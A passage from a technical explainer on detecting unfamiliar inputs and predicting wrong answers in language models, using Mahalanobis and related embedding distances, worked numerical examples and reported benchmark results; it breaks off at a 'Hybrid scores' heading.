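Suppose both models use the same unembedding matrix $W$, with hidden states $h^*$ and $h$. No logit can then differ by more than $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value. A log-probability is a logit minus the log of the softmax denominator. That second term can't differ by more than the largest difference between the logits, so

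$$\text{KL}(p^*\|p) \le 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|.$$

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier three-token model with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), suppose the ideal hidden state is (1.10, 0), which gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the actual one is (0, 1.10), which gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The epistemic part is 0.44, but the bound is 3.11. A small gap between the hidden states guarantees low epistemic uncertainty, but a large gap may have little effect if it lies in directions that barely change the logits.

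The ideal hidden state is also unknown, so the bound alone does not provide a score. For questions about a supplied text, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* approximates the gap with three features: reliance on the text, comprehension of it, and honesty. The method needs few labelled examples and performs better than popular baselines, but the choice of these three features is a hypothesis and does not follow from the bound.

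The bound does not conflict with Wilson and colleagues' results, because the two use different definitions. It measures distance from an ideal model, whereas a Bayesian last layer measures disagreement among plausible weights. The bound also keeps $W$ fixed, so it attributes every error to the features. A Bayesian last layer keeps $h$ fixed and attributes every error to the weights. For a single input, the two descriptions are interchangeable. Changing the weights by

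$$\Delta W = \frac{W(h^*-h)h^\top}{\|h\|^2}$$

gives $(W+\Delta W)h = Wh^*$, exactly the logits that the ideal hidden state would have produced.

The difference appears only across several inputs, because one change to the weights has to work for all of them. Such a change always exists if their hidden states are linearly independent. But if two inputs share a hidden state and have different correct answers, like (1, 0) and (1, 3) in a task where $x_2$ matters, no output weights can get both right, so the error can only be in the features.

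## How do distances between embeddings reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A text is probably unfamiliar if its embedding lies far from the embeddings of texts that the operator considers normal. The embedding is a single vector for the whole text, such as the hidden state at the last token or the average of the hidden states over all tokens. In many tests, distance scores detect a change of topic or genre almost perfectly. They are less reliable when the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the same domain, and they sometimes rank the unfamiliar texts as more familiar.

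### From reference texts to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ reference texts and save one embedding $h_i$ from each.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these embeddings.
3. For a new text with embedding $h$, compute its distance from the mean.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 95% of held-out reference texts stay below.

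The standard choice in step 3 is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu), \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top.$$

Suppose each reference embedding has two entries, and the embeddings have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, which gives 4/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). Reference embeddings often lie 2 units from the mean along the first axis but almost never along the second.

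The variance of a Bayesian last layer has a similar form but measures distance from the origin, so it was the same for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the earlier example. Measuring from the mean removes this problem.

If the reference texts have class labels, each class can have its own mean while all classes share one covariance. The score is then the distance to the nearest class mean. To adapt pretrained models without fine-tuning, *ReMaD* (2026) uses this version instead of Euclidean distance because real clusters are often elongated rather than spherical.

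Subtracting a second distance can help when some directions vary a lot in all kinds of text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fit another Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to a broad background collection. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2_{\text{rel}}(h) = D^2(h) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

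Half the squared distance is a Gaussian's negative log-density plus a constant, so this difference compares how well the two Gaussians explain the text. If the background also has mean (0, 0) but a variance of 4 in both directions, the example becomes:

| New embedding | Squared Euclidean | Squared Mahalanobis | Distance to background | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
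| (0, 2) | 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 |

A deviation along the first axis is equally common in both collections, so it cancels out, leaving only the deviation that is unusual for the reference domain.

### Neighbours and angles

A single Gaussian can fit the reference embeddings poorly. If half of them lie near (−3, 0) and half near (3, 0), their mean is (0, 0), where there are no reference embeddings. A new embedding at (0, 0) still has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible score.

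Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by keeping the reference embeddings themselves. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, define it for a bank of final-layer hidden states as the average distance to the $k$ closest ones:

$$d_k(h) = \frac1k \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{NN}_k(h)} \|h-s\|.$$

The embedding at (0, 0) now scores about 3. But the system has to store and search the bank, and Euclidean distance again gives every direction equal weight.

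Cosine distance, $1 - h\cdot s/(\|h\|\|s\|)$, depends only on the directions of the vectors $h$ and $s$. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so a nearest-neighbour search on normalised embeddings finds the same neighbours with either measure.

A few dominant dimensions can distort both cosine and Euclidean distance. Suppose the first entry of every embedding is 100 and the other entries form a vector of length 20. For two unrelated texts whose remaining entries are perpendicular, the cosine similarity is 10,000/10,400, or 0.96, so everything from unrelated to identical texts falls between 0.96 and 1. The constant entry cancels in Euclidean distance, which puts the two texts 28 units apart. But if the first entry varied between 50 and 150 for reasons unrelated to content, two texts could differ by up to 100 in that entry alone, which would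 outweigh the difference in content. Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean and divides by the variance, so it corrects both problems if the covariance estimate is good.

Real models differ widely in how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, measured the average cosine similarity between last-layer embeddings of different sentences. It was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, an encoder model from 2019, and 0.47 to 0.55 for LLaMA-7B. This clearly leaves more room for cosine distances to vary in LLaMA. But its embeddings are not evenly spread in all directions, since their average similarity would then be close to zero, so the paper overstates the result when it calls them isotropic.

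Vector length can distort Mahalanobis distance too. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 image classifiers and found that in many of them length varied far more than it would under a Gaussian. In one of these models, images with short vectors got low distances whether or not they were familiar, so plain single-colour images could be mistaken for familiar ones. Scaling every vector to length one before fitting the Gaussian consistently improved detection. The final normalisation in a language model already removes most variation in length, so the correction may matter less there. But averaging over tokens restores some of that variation, because the average is shorter when the vectors point in different directions.

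### Too many dimensions for the data

A covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional embeddings has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}097/2$ free entries, or about 8.4 million. The embeddings of 1,000 reference texts vary around their mean in at most 999 directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 other directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

With slightly more texts than dimensions, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse is inaccurate. When a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian is fitted to 5,000 texts, those texts always have an average squared distance of 4,096. If the embeddings are truly Gaussian, new texts from the same source average about 22,700, because the fit underestimates the variance in many directions. A threshold based on the fitting texts would therefore flag almost every new text, which is why step 4 requires held-out texts.

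Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\Sigma + \alpha s I,$$

where $s$ is the average variance over all directions and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. No direction then has zero variance, so the inverse exists. In the two-dimensional example, $s$ is 2.125. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores of 1 and 16 become 1.05 and 9.1. Shrinkage keeps the order but puts less trust in the very small variance. The prior precision in a Bayesian last layer has the same effect, since it also adds a multiple of the identity before the inversion.

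Principal component analysis (PCA) instead rotates the embeddings so that their entries are uncorrelated and keeps only the directions with the most variance. This makes the fit stable but may discard the directions that reveal an unfamiliar input. If PCA kept only the first axis of the example, (0, 2) would score zero.

Robust density estimation combines a form of PCA with a way to reduce the influence of outliers. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found that the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers had variances as small as $10^{-12}$ in some of their 768 directions. A deviation of 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance. Their method first applies kernel PCA, which can find curved as well as straight patterns, and keeps a limited number of components. It then searches for the subset of reference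 embeddings whose covariance has the smallest determinant. The determinant reflects the volume that the points occupy, so this subset leaves out stray points that would shift the mean and inflate the covariance. The method flags new texts as suspicious if they have low density under the resulting Gaussian.

Yoo and colleagues designed the method to detect texts in which an attacker has swapped words to fool a classifier. It had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The altered texts stay close to ordinary ones in meaning, so the result may not hold for texts on a new topic.

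### The first tests on transformers

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a dialogue system could recognise requests it was not built to handle. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers to identify a user's intent, such as checking the weather, then mixed in requests outside the known intents. They used three datasets: CLINC150 has 150 intents, ROSTD has 12, and SNIPS has seven. For SNIPS, they held out some of the intents in each run. The table gives AUROC for telling known from unknown requests, averaged over ten runs, and includes an older convolutional network (CNN) for comparison.

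| Dataset | RoBERTa, top class probability | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | CNN, top class probability | CNN, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.937 | 0.871 |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance performed best on all three datasets. Its small gains in AUROC matter in use. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown requests in CLINC150, the share of known requests wrongly flagged fell from 11.6% to 6.8%. With BERT, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.973 on the same dataset, about level with the 0.969 published for BERT with SNGP, the distance-preserving method described earlier. Using Mahalanobis distance required no change to training.

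The geometry explains much of this. Fine-tuned RoBERTa put each intent in a tight cluster, and the cluster centres were nearly perpendicular and equally far from the origin. Known requests therefore varied mostly in about 150 directions, one for each intent, and unknown requests stood out in the others. Keeping only the highest-variance components would discard the information that separates the two groups. Without fine-tuning, the same plot showed almost no difference between known and unknown requests. Euclidean distance did far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance.

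The detector made many of its errors on requests close to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar.

### Summaries, translations and the failure of perplexity

Ren and colleagues moved from classification to generation. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model, to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and trained a smaller transformer to translate English into French. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the input and the decoder writes the output. Averaging the final-layer vectors of each gives an input embedding and an output embedding. For summaries, they fitted the reference Gaussian to 10,000 BBC examples and the background Gaussian to 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of web text.

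The table gives AUROC for distinguishing BBC articles from other texts. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom are also news, while the Reddit stories and SAMSum dialogues are very different from BBC articles.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
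| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the familiar BBC articles. One common failure was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can be highly predictable once the model has started writing it, so its perplexity may be low even though it has nothing to do with the article. Perplexity measures how predictable the output is, which need not depend on how familiar the input is.

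The relative distance helped most on news from other publishers, where the shift was small. A logistic classifier trained to separate reference from background embeddings did even better on CNN/Daily Mail inputs, at 0.997, but it gave nearby and distant domains similar scores. The relative distance placed other publishers' news between the BBC articles and the dialogues.

In translation, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine datasets, while the relative distance computed on input embeddings reached 0.80 to 0.97 on all but one. Ren and colleagues conclude that input embeddings work better for translation and output embeddings for summaries. For translation, however, the better choice depends on the distance score. Input embeddings did slightly better on eight of the nine datasets with the relative distance, but output embeddings did better on eight with the plain distance.

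Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this work in *AP-OOD* and got more mixed results. Perplexity again did badly on summaries, with an average AUROC of 0.64 against 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance on inputs. But on translation, perplexity averaged 0.72, slightly above Mahalanobis distance at 0.71. On subtitles, perplexity's AUROC was 0.91, whereas Ren and colleagues had measured 0.36. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a source sentence leaves a translator little freedom, so high perplexity is more likely to indicate a problem in translation than in summarisation. That can't explain why two experiments on the same translation task disagree. One difference is that Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps, and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000.

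The distance on summary outputs did not replicate well either. Its score on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 0.94 to 0.63. Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used generated ones, which may explain some of the gap.

Hofmann and colleagues also point out that averaging over tokens can hide differences between texts. If one text has token vectors at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has them at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the texts. Their method, AP-OOD, writes the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions and learns a separate weighted average of the tokens for each direction. With equal weights, it reduces to the ordinary distance. On CNN/Daily Mail inputs, AP-OOD raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.97. It learns from familiar text alone, although the researchers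 used some outside text to choose its settings.

### What changes in decoder-only models

Most current language models, including LLaMA, have no separate encoder. Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the embedding of the last token. In their far-domain tests, the reference texts were film-review sentences (SST-2) or newsgroup posts, and the unfamiliar texts came from other tasks, such as classifying questions. In the near-domain tests, half of CLINC150's banking or travel intents were familiar and the other half were not. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-7B before and after fine-tuning on the familiar classes.

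| Reference texts | Shift | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after | Top class probability, before | Top class probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Far | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.905 | 0.947 |
| Newsgroup posts | Far | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.441 | 0.959 |
| Banking requests | Near | 0.896 | 0.958 | 0.720 | 0.936 |
| Travel requests | Near | 0.895 | 0.980 | 0.584 | 0.942 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the distance score on near shifts but made almost no difference on far ones, where the score was already nearly perfect. A pretrained model already separates a newsgroup post from a trivia question, but it is less likely to separate a request about a bank transfer from one about a balance until it is trained to tell similar intents apart.

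Fine-tuning improved the probabilities even more than the distances. Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned which class names to produce, so the probability it gave to the first token of a class name meant little. The "before" columns therefore exaggerate the advantage of distances. After fine-tuning, distances scored only slightly higher than probabilities on banking requests, 0.958 compared with 0.936.

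A larger model can partly replace fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA-65B had an AUROC of 0.951 on banking and 0.959 on travel. Results did not improve steadily with size, since the 30B model did no better than the 7B model on banking. Compression can make detection worse. Storing the 7B model's weights as 8-bit numbers lowered its AUROC on film reviews from 0.991 to 0.955.

How a model is fine-tuned also affects detection. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's unembedding matrix with a classifier, the model overfitted more, and all the detectors did worse than when it learned to generate the class name as text. Even with generative training, detection could decline if training went on too long, possibly because of the feature collapse described earlier. RoBERTa's results on far shifts also suggest that fine-tuning can hurt detection. With newsgroup posts as the reference, its Mahalanobis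 AUROC was 0.998 without fine-tuning and 0.983 with it, although the two figures come from different experiments.

Liu and colleagues recommend cosine distance, which performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance with the full reference data and better with few examples. With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5 on every dataset, because each example is its own class mean and the covariance is zero. Cosine distance reached 0.91 to 0.99. With five examples per class on the banking dataset, cosine distance reached 0.96 and Mahalanobis distance 0.86.

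The near-perfect far-domain results come from fairly easy tests. Newsgroup posts and trivia questions differ in length and format as well as topic, and a detector can use any of these differences.

Hofmann and colleagues ran a harder test on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model. Its training data, a broad collection called the Pile, is public, so they could use it as the reference. The table gives AUROC for detecting texts from five other sources.

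| Source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Chan posts | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Company annual reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Clinical notes | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Twitter posts | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Perplexity beat both standard distances on four of the five sources. This does not contradict the summarisation result, because here perplexity measures how predictable the input itself is. A decoder-only model gives a probability to every token it reads, so perplexity can be computed for any prompt. The task was also harder for the distances than in Liu and colleagues' tests, because one Gaussian had to cover everything from code to novels, and such a broad reference leaves little outside it. The success of AP-OOD suggests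 that the token vectors contain a useful signal that averaging removes. Still, this is a single experiment on a model with 160 million parameters.

### Why some unfamiliar texts look too familiar

An AUROC of 0.35 on 4Chan posts means Mahalanobis distance usually ranked them as more familiar than text from the Pile. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) examines how this can happen, using five language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. Saghir applied a Mahalanobis distance to nine measurements of how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, so the results are only indirect evidence about last-layer embeddings, although the mathematics applies to any embedding.

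For a group of texts with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance from the reference is

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = (\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \text{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

The first term depends on how far away the group's centre is, and the second on how widely the group spreads. With nine dimensions, the reference texts have an average squared distance of 9. Suppose an unusual group's centre is at a squared distance of 1, but the group has only half the reference variance in every direction. Its average squared distance is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so most of its members will probably look more familiar than the reference texts do.

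This happened with hate-speech tweets, where the distance had an AUROC of 0.444 with non-hateful tweets as the reference. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the same nine measurements reached 0.644, so the measurements did contain information about the difference. The hateful tweets had a more distant centre but a smaller spread. Ironic tweets showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.435, and nearest-neighbour distance also ranked them backwards.

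Saghir then moved the unfamiliar points towards or away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam messages, because spam's wider spread had been helping detection. The adjustment explains the problem but can't solve it, because it requires labels showing which points are unfamiliar. The problem is also not universal, as he found no further clear reversals in ten earlier sets of results.

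Length can produce the opposite error, making a score look more effective than it is. One score that Saghir tested, based on how hidden states spread and drift, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC fell to 0.530 among messages of similar length. The Mahalanobis score hardly changed on the same data, so the effect depends on the method, but it could be present in studies that don't match lengths.

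### Out of which distribution?

"Out of distribution" has a fairly clear meaning for a model trained on a fixed set of BBC articles, but not for a large language model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the training datasets are so large that it is hard to say what they leave out. Developers also often keep them secret. Hofmann and colleagues add that training happens in several phases, so it is unclear whether the relevant distribution is the web text, the instruction examples or some mixture.

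Most tests label inputs as familiar or unfamiliar by the dataset they come from, which can mislead. Ren and colleagues' relative distance failed to detect only one translation dataset, a set of legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.39. That dataset shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so the detector may have been right to treat it as familiar. Podolskiy and colleagues found that CLINC150 labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as unknown, although weather is one of its intents.

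Saghir offers a more practical definition of unfamiliar inputs as those that differ from a reference set for the deployment, whether or not the model saw similar text in pre-training. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* likewise suggests defining them by their relevance to the task. For example, a bank can collect ordinary customer questions, fit a Gaussian to their embeddings and flag any input whose embedding is far from that distribution.

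Under this definition, a request for a sonnet is out of distribution for the bank's assistant, even though the model was certainly trained on sonnets and may write a good one. What the score means therefore depends on the reference texts, so two operators using the same model can reasonably get opposite results for the same prompt.

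## Do distances from familiar text predict wrong answers?

Distance from familiar text is usually a poor way to rank answers by correctness, even when it detects unfamiliar text almost perfectly. It becomes more useful when a method also learns from answers marked right or wrong, and when the method combines distance with token probabilities.

### The benchmark result

In LM-Polygraph, Vashurin and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation on answers from two open models. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over each answer's tokens and fitted the scores on 1,000 training examples per dataset. The table gives PRR for Mistral 7B. CoQA asks questions about a supplied passage, and GSM8k consists of grade-school math problems.

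| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Mahalanobis | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

On the first three datasets, rejecting the answers with the largest Mahalanobis distances was slightly worse than rejecting answers at random. Results for Stable LM 2 12B were similar, with a PRR of −0.14 to −0.02 on those datasets and 0.29 on GSM8k. In translation, where the trained model COMET graded the output, Mahalanobis distance had a PRR between −0.05 and 0.06, while MSP had a PRR between 0.31 and 0.50.

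GSM8k is the exception, although MSP still did better there with both models. GSM8k's reference solutions average about 129 tokens, compared with three or four for answers in the other three datasets. A failed solution may look different from a successful one, for example because it rambles, but a wrong one-word answer has few ways to look odd.

The fit may be part of the problem, because 1,000 examples are too few for Mistral 7B's 4,096 dimensions. Robust density estimation reduces the number of dimensions before fitting, but it was clearly better only on MMLU.

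### Why a false answer can look familiar

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 estimators and also found distance scores near the bottom. They suggest this is because a hallucinated answer is still a sample from the model, so its hidden states need not be unusual. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are both ordinary sentences, and averaging their hidden states over tokens makes them even more alike. A correct answer can also be unusual. "Thimphu", the capital of Bhutan, might lie farther from the typical city name than "Sydney" does.

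A PRR below zero means that wrong answers tend to look more typical than right ones. This could be partly due to averaging. The average of twenty varied token vectors tends to lie closer to the overall mean than the average of two, so long answers can look familiar even if they contain more errors. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because when Vashurin and colleagues grouped answers by length, Mahalanobis distance had a negative PRR in six of the seven groups. The lowest PRR was −0.48, for answers of 7 to 24 symbols. But those groups pool several tasks, so the negative PRRs may partly reflect which task an answer came from.

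### One mean or two

Labels help because they show which direction in the hidden space goes with errors. Suppose correct answers have mean $\mu_c$, wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$, and both have covariance $\Sigma$. Subtracting the squared distance to the wrong mean from the squared distance to the correct one gives

$$D_c^2(h) - D_w^2(h) = 2(\mu_w-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \mu_w^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_w.$$

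Both distances contain the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, so it cancels in their difference. This leaves a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes.

Ren and colleagues show that relative Mahalanobis distance also reduces to a binary classifier under certain conditions. But their two groups were reference text and background text, so the resulting direction indicates unfamiliar text rather than wrong answers.

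In the table, the correct mean is (0, 0), the wrong mean is (1, 0), and the covariance is the identity matrix. The difference between the distances is then $2h_1 - 1$, and a positive value suggests an error.

| Hidden state | Squared distance to correct mean | Squared distance to wrong mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| (−2, 0) | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are equally far from the correct mean, although only (2, 0) resembles a wrong answer. The point (0, 3) is farthest from the correct mean, but it is still slightly closer to that mean than to the wrong one.

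Extra dimensions make this much worse. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, both groups are Gaussian with the identity covariance, and their means are one unit apart. The squared distance to the correct mean averages 4,096 for correct answers and 4,097 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 91 in each group, so the distance has an AUROC of only 0.503. The linear score ignores the 4,095 irrelevant directions and has an AUROC of 0.76. The means would have to be about 9.6 units apart for the single distance to do as well.

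A single distance is far more sensitive to spread, as with the hate-speech tweets described earlier. If wrong answers had the same mean as correct ones but 5% more variance in every direction, the distance would have an AUROC of 0.94. With 5% less variance, the AUROC would be 0.05, and the ranking would be almost completely reversed. The real effects should be weaker, because real hidden states vary in fewer effective directions and are not exactly Gaussian.

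### Distances for each token, fitted to correct answers

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, use labels without training a probe on the hidden states themselves. Their method has six steps:

1. Generate answers to the training questions and grade them. On five datasets, including MMLU and TriviaQA, an answer counts as correct for the reference set only if it exactly matches the expected one. On the others, it needs a score above 0.3 from AlignScore, a model that estimates how well one text supports another.
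2. Divide the graded answers into two parts. From one part, collect the hidden states of every token in the correct answers, and compute a mean and covariance for each layer.
3. For each answer in the other part, compute every token's squared Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 32 numbers per answer, one for each block.
4. Use PCA to reduce these numbers to ten, because distances at different layers can be highly correlated, which makes a regression prone to overfitting.
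5. Fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from the ten numbers and MSP.
6. Recompute the means and covariances from all the training answers.

A relative version also subtracts each token's distance to a background collection of generated text.

Averaging the distances preserves information that averaging the vectors removes. For an answer with token vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$ and average $\bar h$,

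$$\frac1T\sum_t D^2(h_t) = D^2(\bar h) + \frac1T\sum_t (h_t-\bar h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\bar h).$$

The extra term measures how widely the tokens spread within the answer. For example, in one dimension with a reference mean of 0 and variance of 1, tokens at 3 and −3 average to 0, so their average has distance 0, but each token has a squared distance of 9. Using individual tokens also provides many more vectors for estimating the covariance, which may account for some of the improvement.

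Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of questions and summaries. Distances computed on answer averages had a PRR near or below zero on most of the datasets. They usually did best at the last layer, but even there they were often little better than random. Token-level distances usually did best in the middle layers, and they outperformed distances on answer averages on every dataset except the SamSum dialogues, where all the distance scores performed about equally. Restricting the reference set to correct answers raised PRR the most, by 0.2 to 0.3, on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

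The table gives PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, using the relative distances. SciQ contains science questions, and XSum contains the BBC articles from the earlier summarisation tests. AlignScore measured quality on all datasets except MMLU and GSM8k, where the measure was accuracy. The last column gives PRR for a hybrid score explained below.

| Dataset | MSP | Regression on distances | Regression on distances and MSP | Hybrid |
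|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| XSum | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |

The combined regression had twice MSP's PRR on MMLU and a much higher PRR on GSM8k and MedQUAD. Its PRR was only 0.015 higher than MSP's on TriviaQA, and it was lower on SciQ and CoQA. The distances seem to help most where MSP is weak.

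Gemma's results support this interpretation. On MMLU, its MSP had a PRR of 0.784, and the combined regression scored slightly lower, at 0.769. On MedQUAD, with quality measured by word overlap, the regression raised PRR from −0.389 to 0.711, but perplexity reached 0.757 without any labels. Most of the regression's gain could therefore have come from correcting for length. With quality measured by AlignScore instead, the regression clearly outperformed perplexity, 0.528 to 0.321.

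The SciQ results suggest that the regression is somewhat fragile. Adding MSP to the relative distances left PRR unchanged at 0.542, even though MSP alone scored 0.582. Adding MSP to the plain distances lowered PRR from 0.385 to 0.178. An extra useful input cannot worsen a regression's fit to its own training data, so something must change between training and testing. The cause may be step 6, which alters the distances after the regression has learned its weights.

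### Is this better than an ordinary probe?

The two-mean calculation suggests that a probe should predict errors better than a distance, because a squared distance has no sign. A regression on 32 distances learns which layers matter, but the distances still don't show whether a token lies on the correct-answer or wrong-answer side of the mean. The relative distance partly avoids this problem because it has a direction, but that direction runs from correct answers to background text rather than to wrong answers.

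The distances still compared well with SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on middle-layer hidden states. Without MSP, the regression on relative distances had a higher PRR than SAPLMA on SciQ (0.542 against 0.388) and CoQA (0.324 against 0.082), and about the same on GSM8k. SAPLMA was better on TriviaQA, at 0.522 against 0.394. A regression with ten inputs is far less prone to overfitting than a network with thousands, which may compensate for the fact that distances don't record direction. The regression also uses every layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using distances.

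Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored individual claims in long answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. The token distances had an AUROC of 0.647 for detecting false claims, compared with 0.620 for the probability of the claim's tokens and 0.489 for SAPLMA. Claim-conditioned probability, which accounts for whether the model's alternative tokens would change the claim's meaning, reached 0.716 alone and 0.739 when combined with the distances in a regression.

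On most datasets, the method did almost as well with 200 to 500 labeled training answers as with 2,000 to 5,000. The combined regression added 7.6% to the time needed to generate an answer, and the hybrid added 5.3%. The SAPLMA probe added 0.04%, while methods that sample five answers and compare them added 315% to 700%.

### When the test dataset is new

Labels from the right task may not be available, so Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and trained on 400 examples from each of the others. The table gives PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. The quality measure is word overlap for SamSum and the same as before for the other datasets.

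| Test dataset | MSP | Regression, trained on the same dataset | Regression, trained on other datasets | Hybrid, trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.452 | 0.383 | 0.207 | 0.413 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

The regression's PRR rose slightly on SciQ but fell on the other four datasets, dropping below MSP's on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The change of subject may not be the only cause of the fall, because this test also used AlignScore as the training target for every dataset, including MMLU. SAPLMA had a lower PRR than the regression on every dataset except SamSum, where it scored 0.241, and on MMLU it fell to −0.097.

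The hybrid was more stable and scored close to MSP or above it. But on MMLU, it did much better after training on other datasets (0.770) than after training on MMLU itself (0.609). More relevant training data should not make a score worse, so the hybrid may depend heavily on how its settings are tuned.

### Hybrid scores

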